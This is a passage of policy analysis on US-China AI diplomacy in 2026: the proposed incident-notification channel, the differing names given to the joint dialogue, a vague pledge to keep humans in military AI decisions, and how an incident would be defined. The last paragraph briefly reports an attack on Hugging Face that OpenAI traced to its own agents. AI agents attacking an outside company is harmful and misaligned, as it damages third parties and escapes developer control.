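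Official dialogue between the United States and China has been modest so far. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026 and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Their leaders then agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published almost the same text, except that the American version created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese version an "AI Dialogue". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

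On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round, in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. That would have been the first real step towards a common evaluation standard. After the summit he instead described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He was imprecise about its scope, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller set. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

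An incident channel is probably the easiest thing for the United States and China to share. Neither country benefits from it unless the other uses it, so neither gains by staying out while its rival joins, and a warning need not reveal how a model works. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system to the Security Council, but it was to follow a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a way for governments to check each other's promises. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts. According to VOA, the channel was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

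The United States and China need to agree on what counts as an incident before a system for notifying each other can work. Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security. The attack on Hugging Face hit a private company, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under a narrow definition, the American government would not have had to tell China about the attack.
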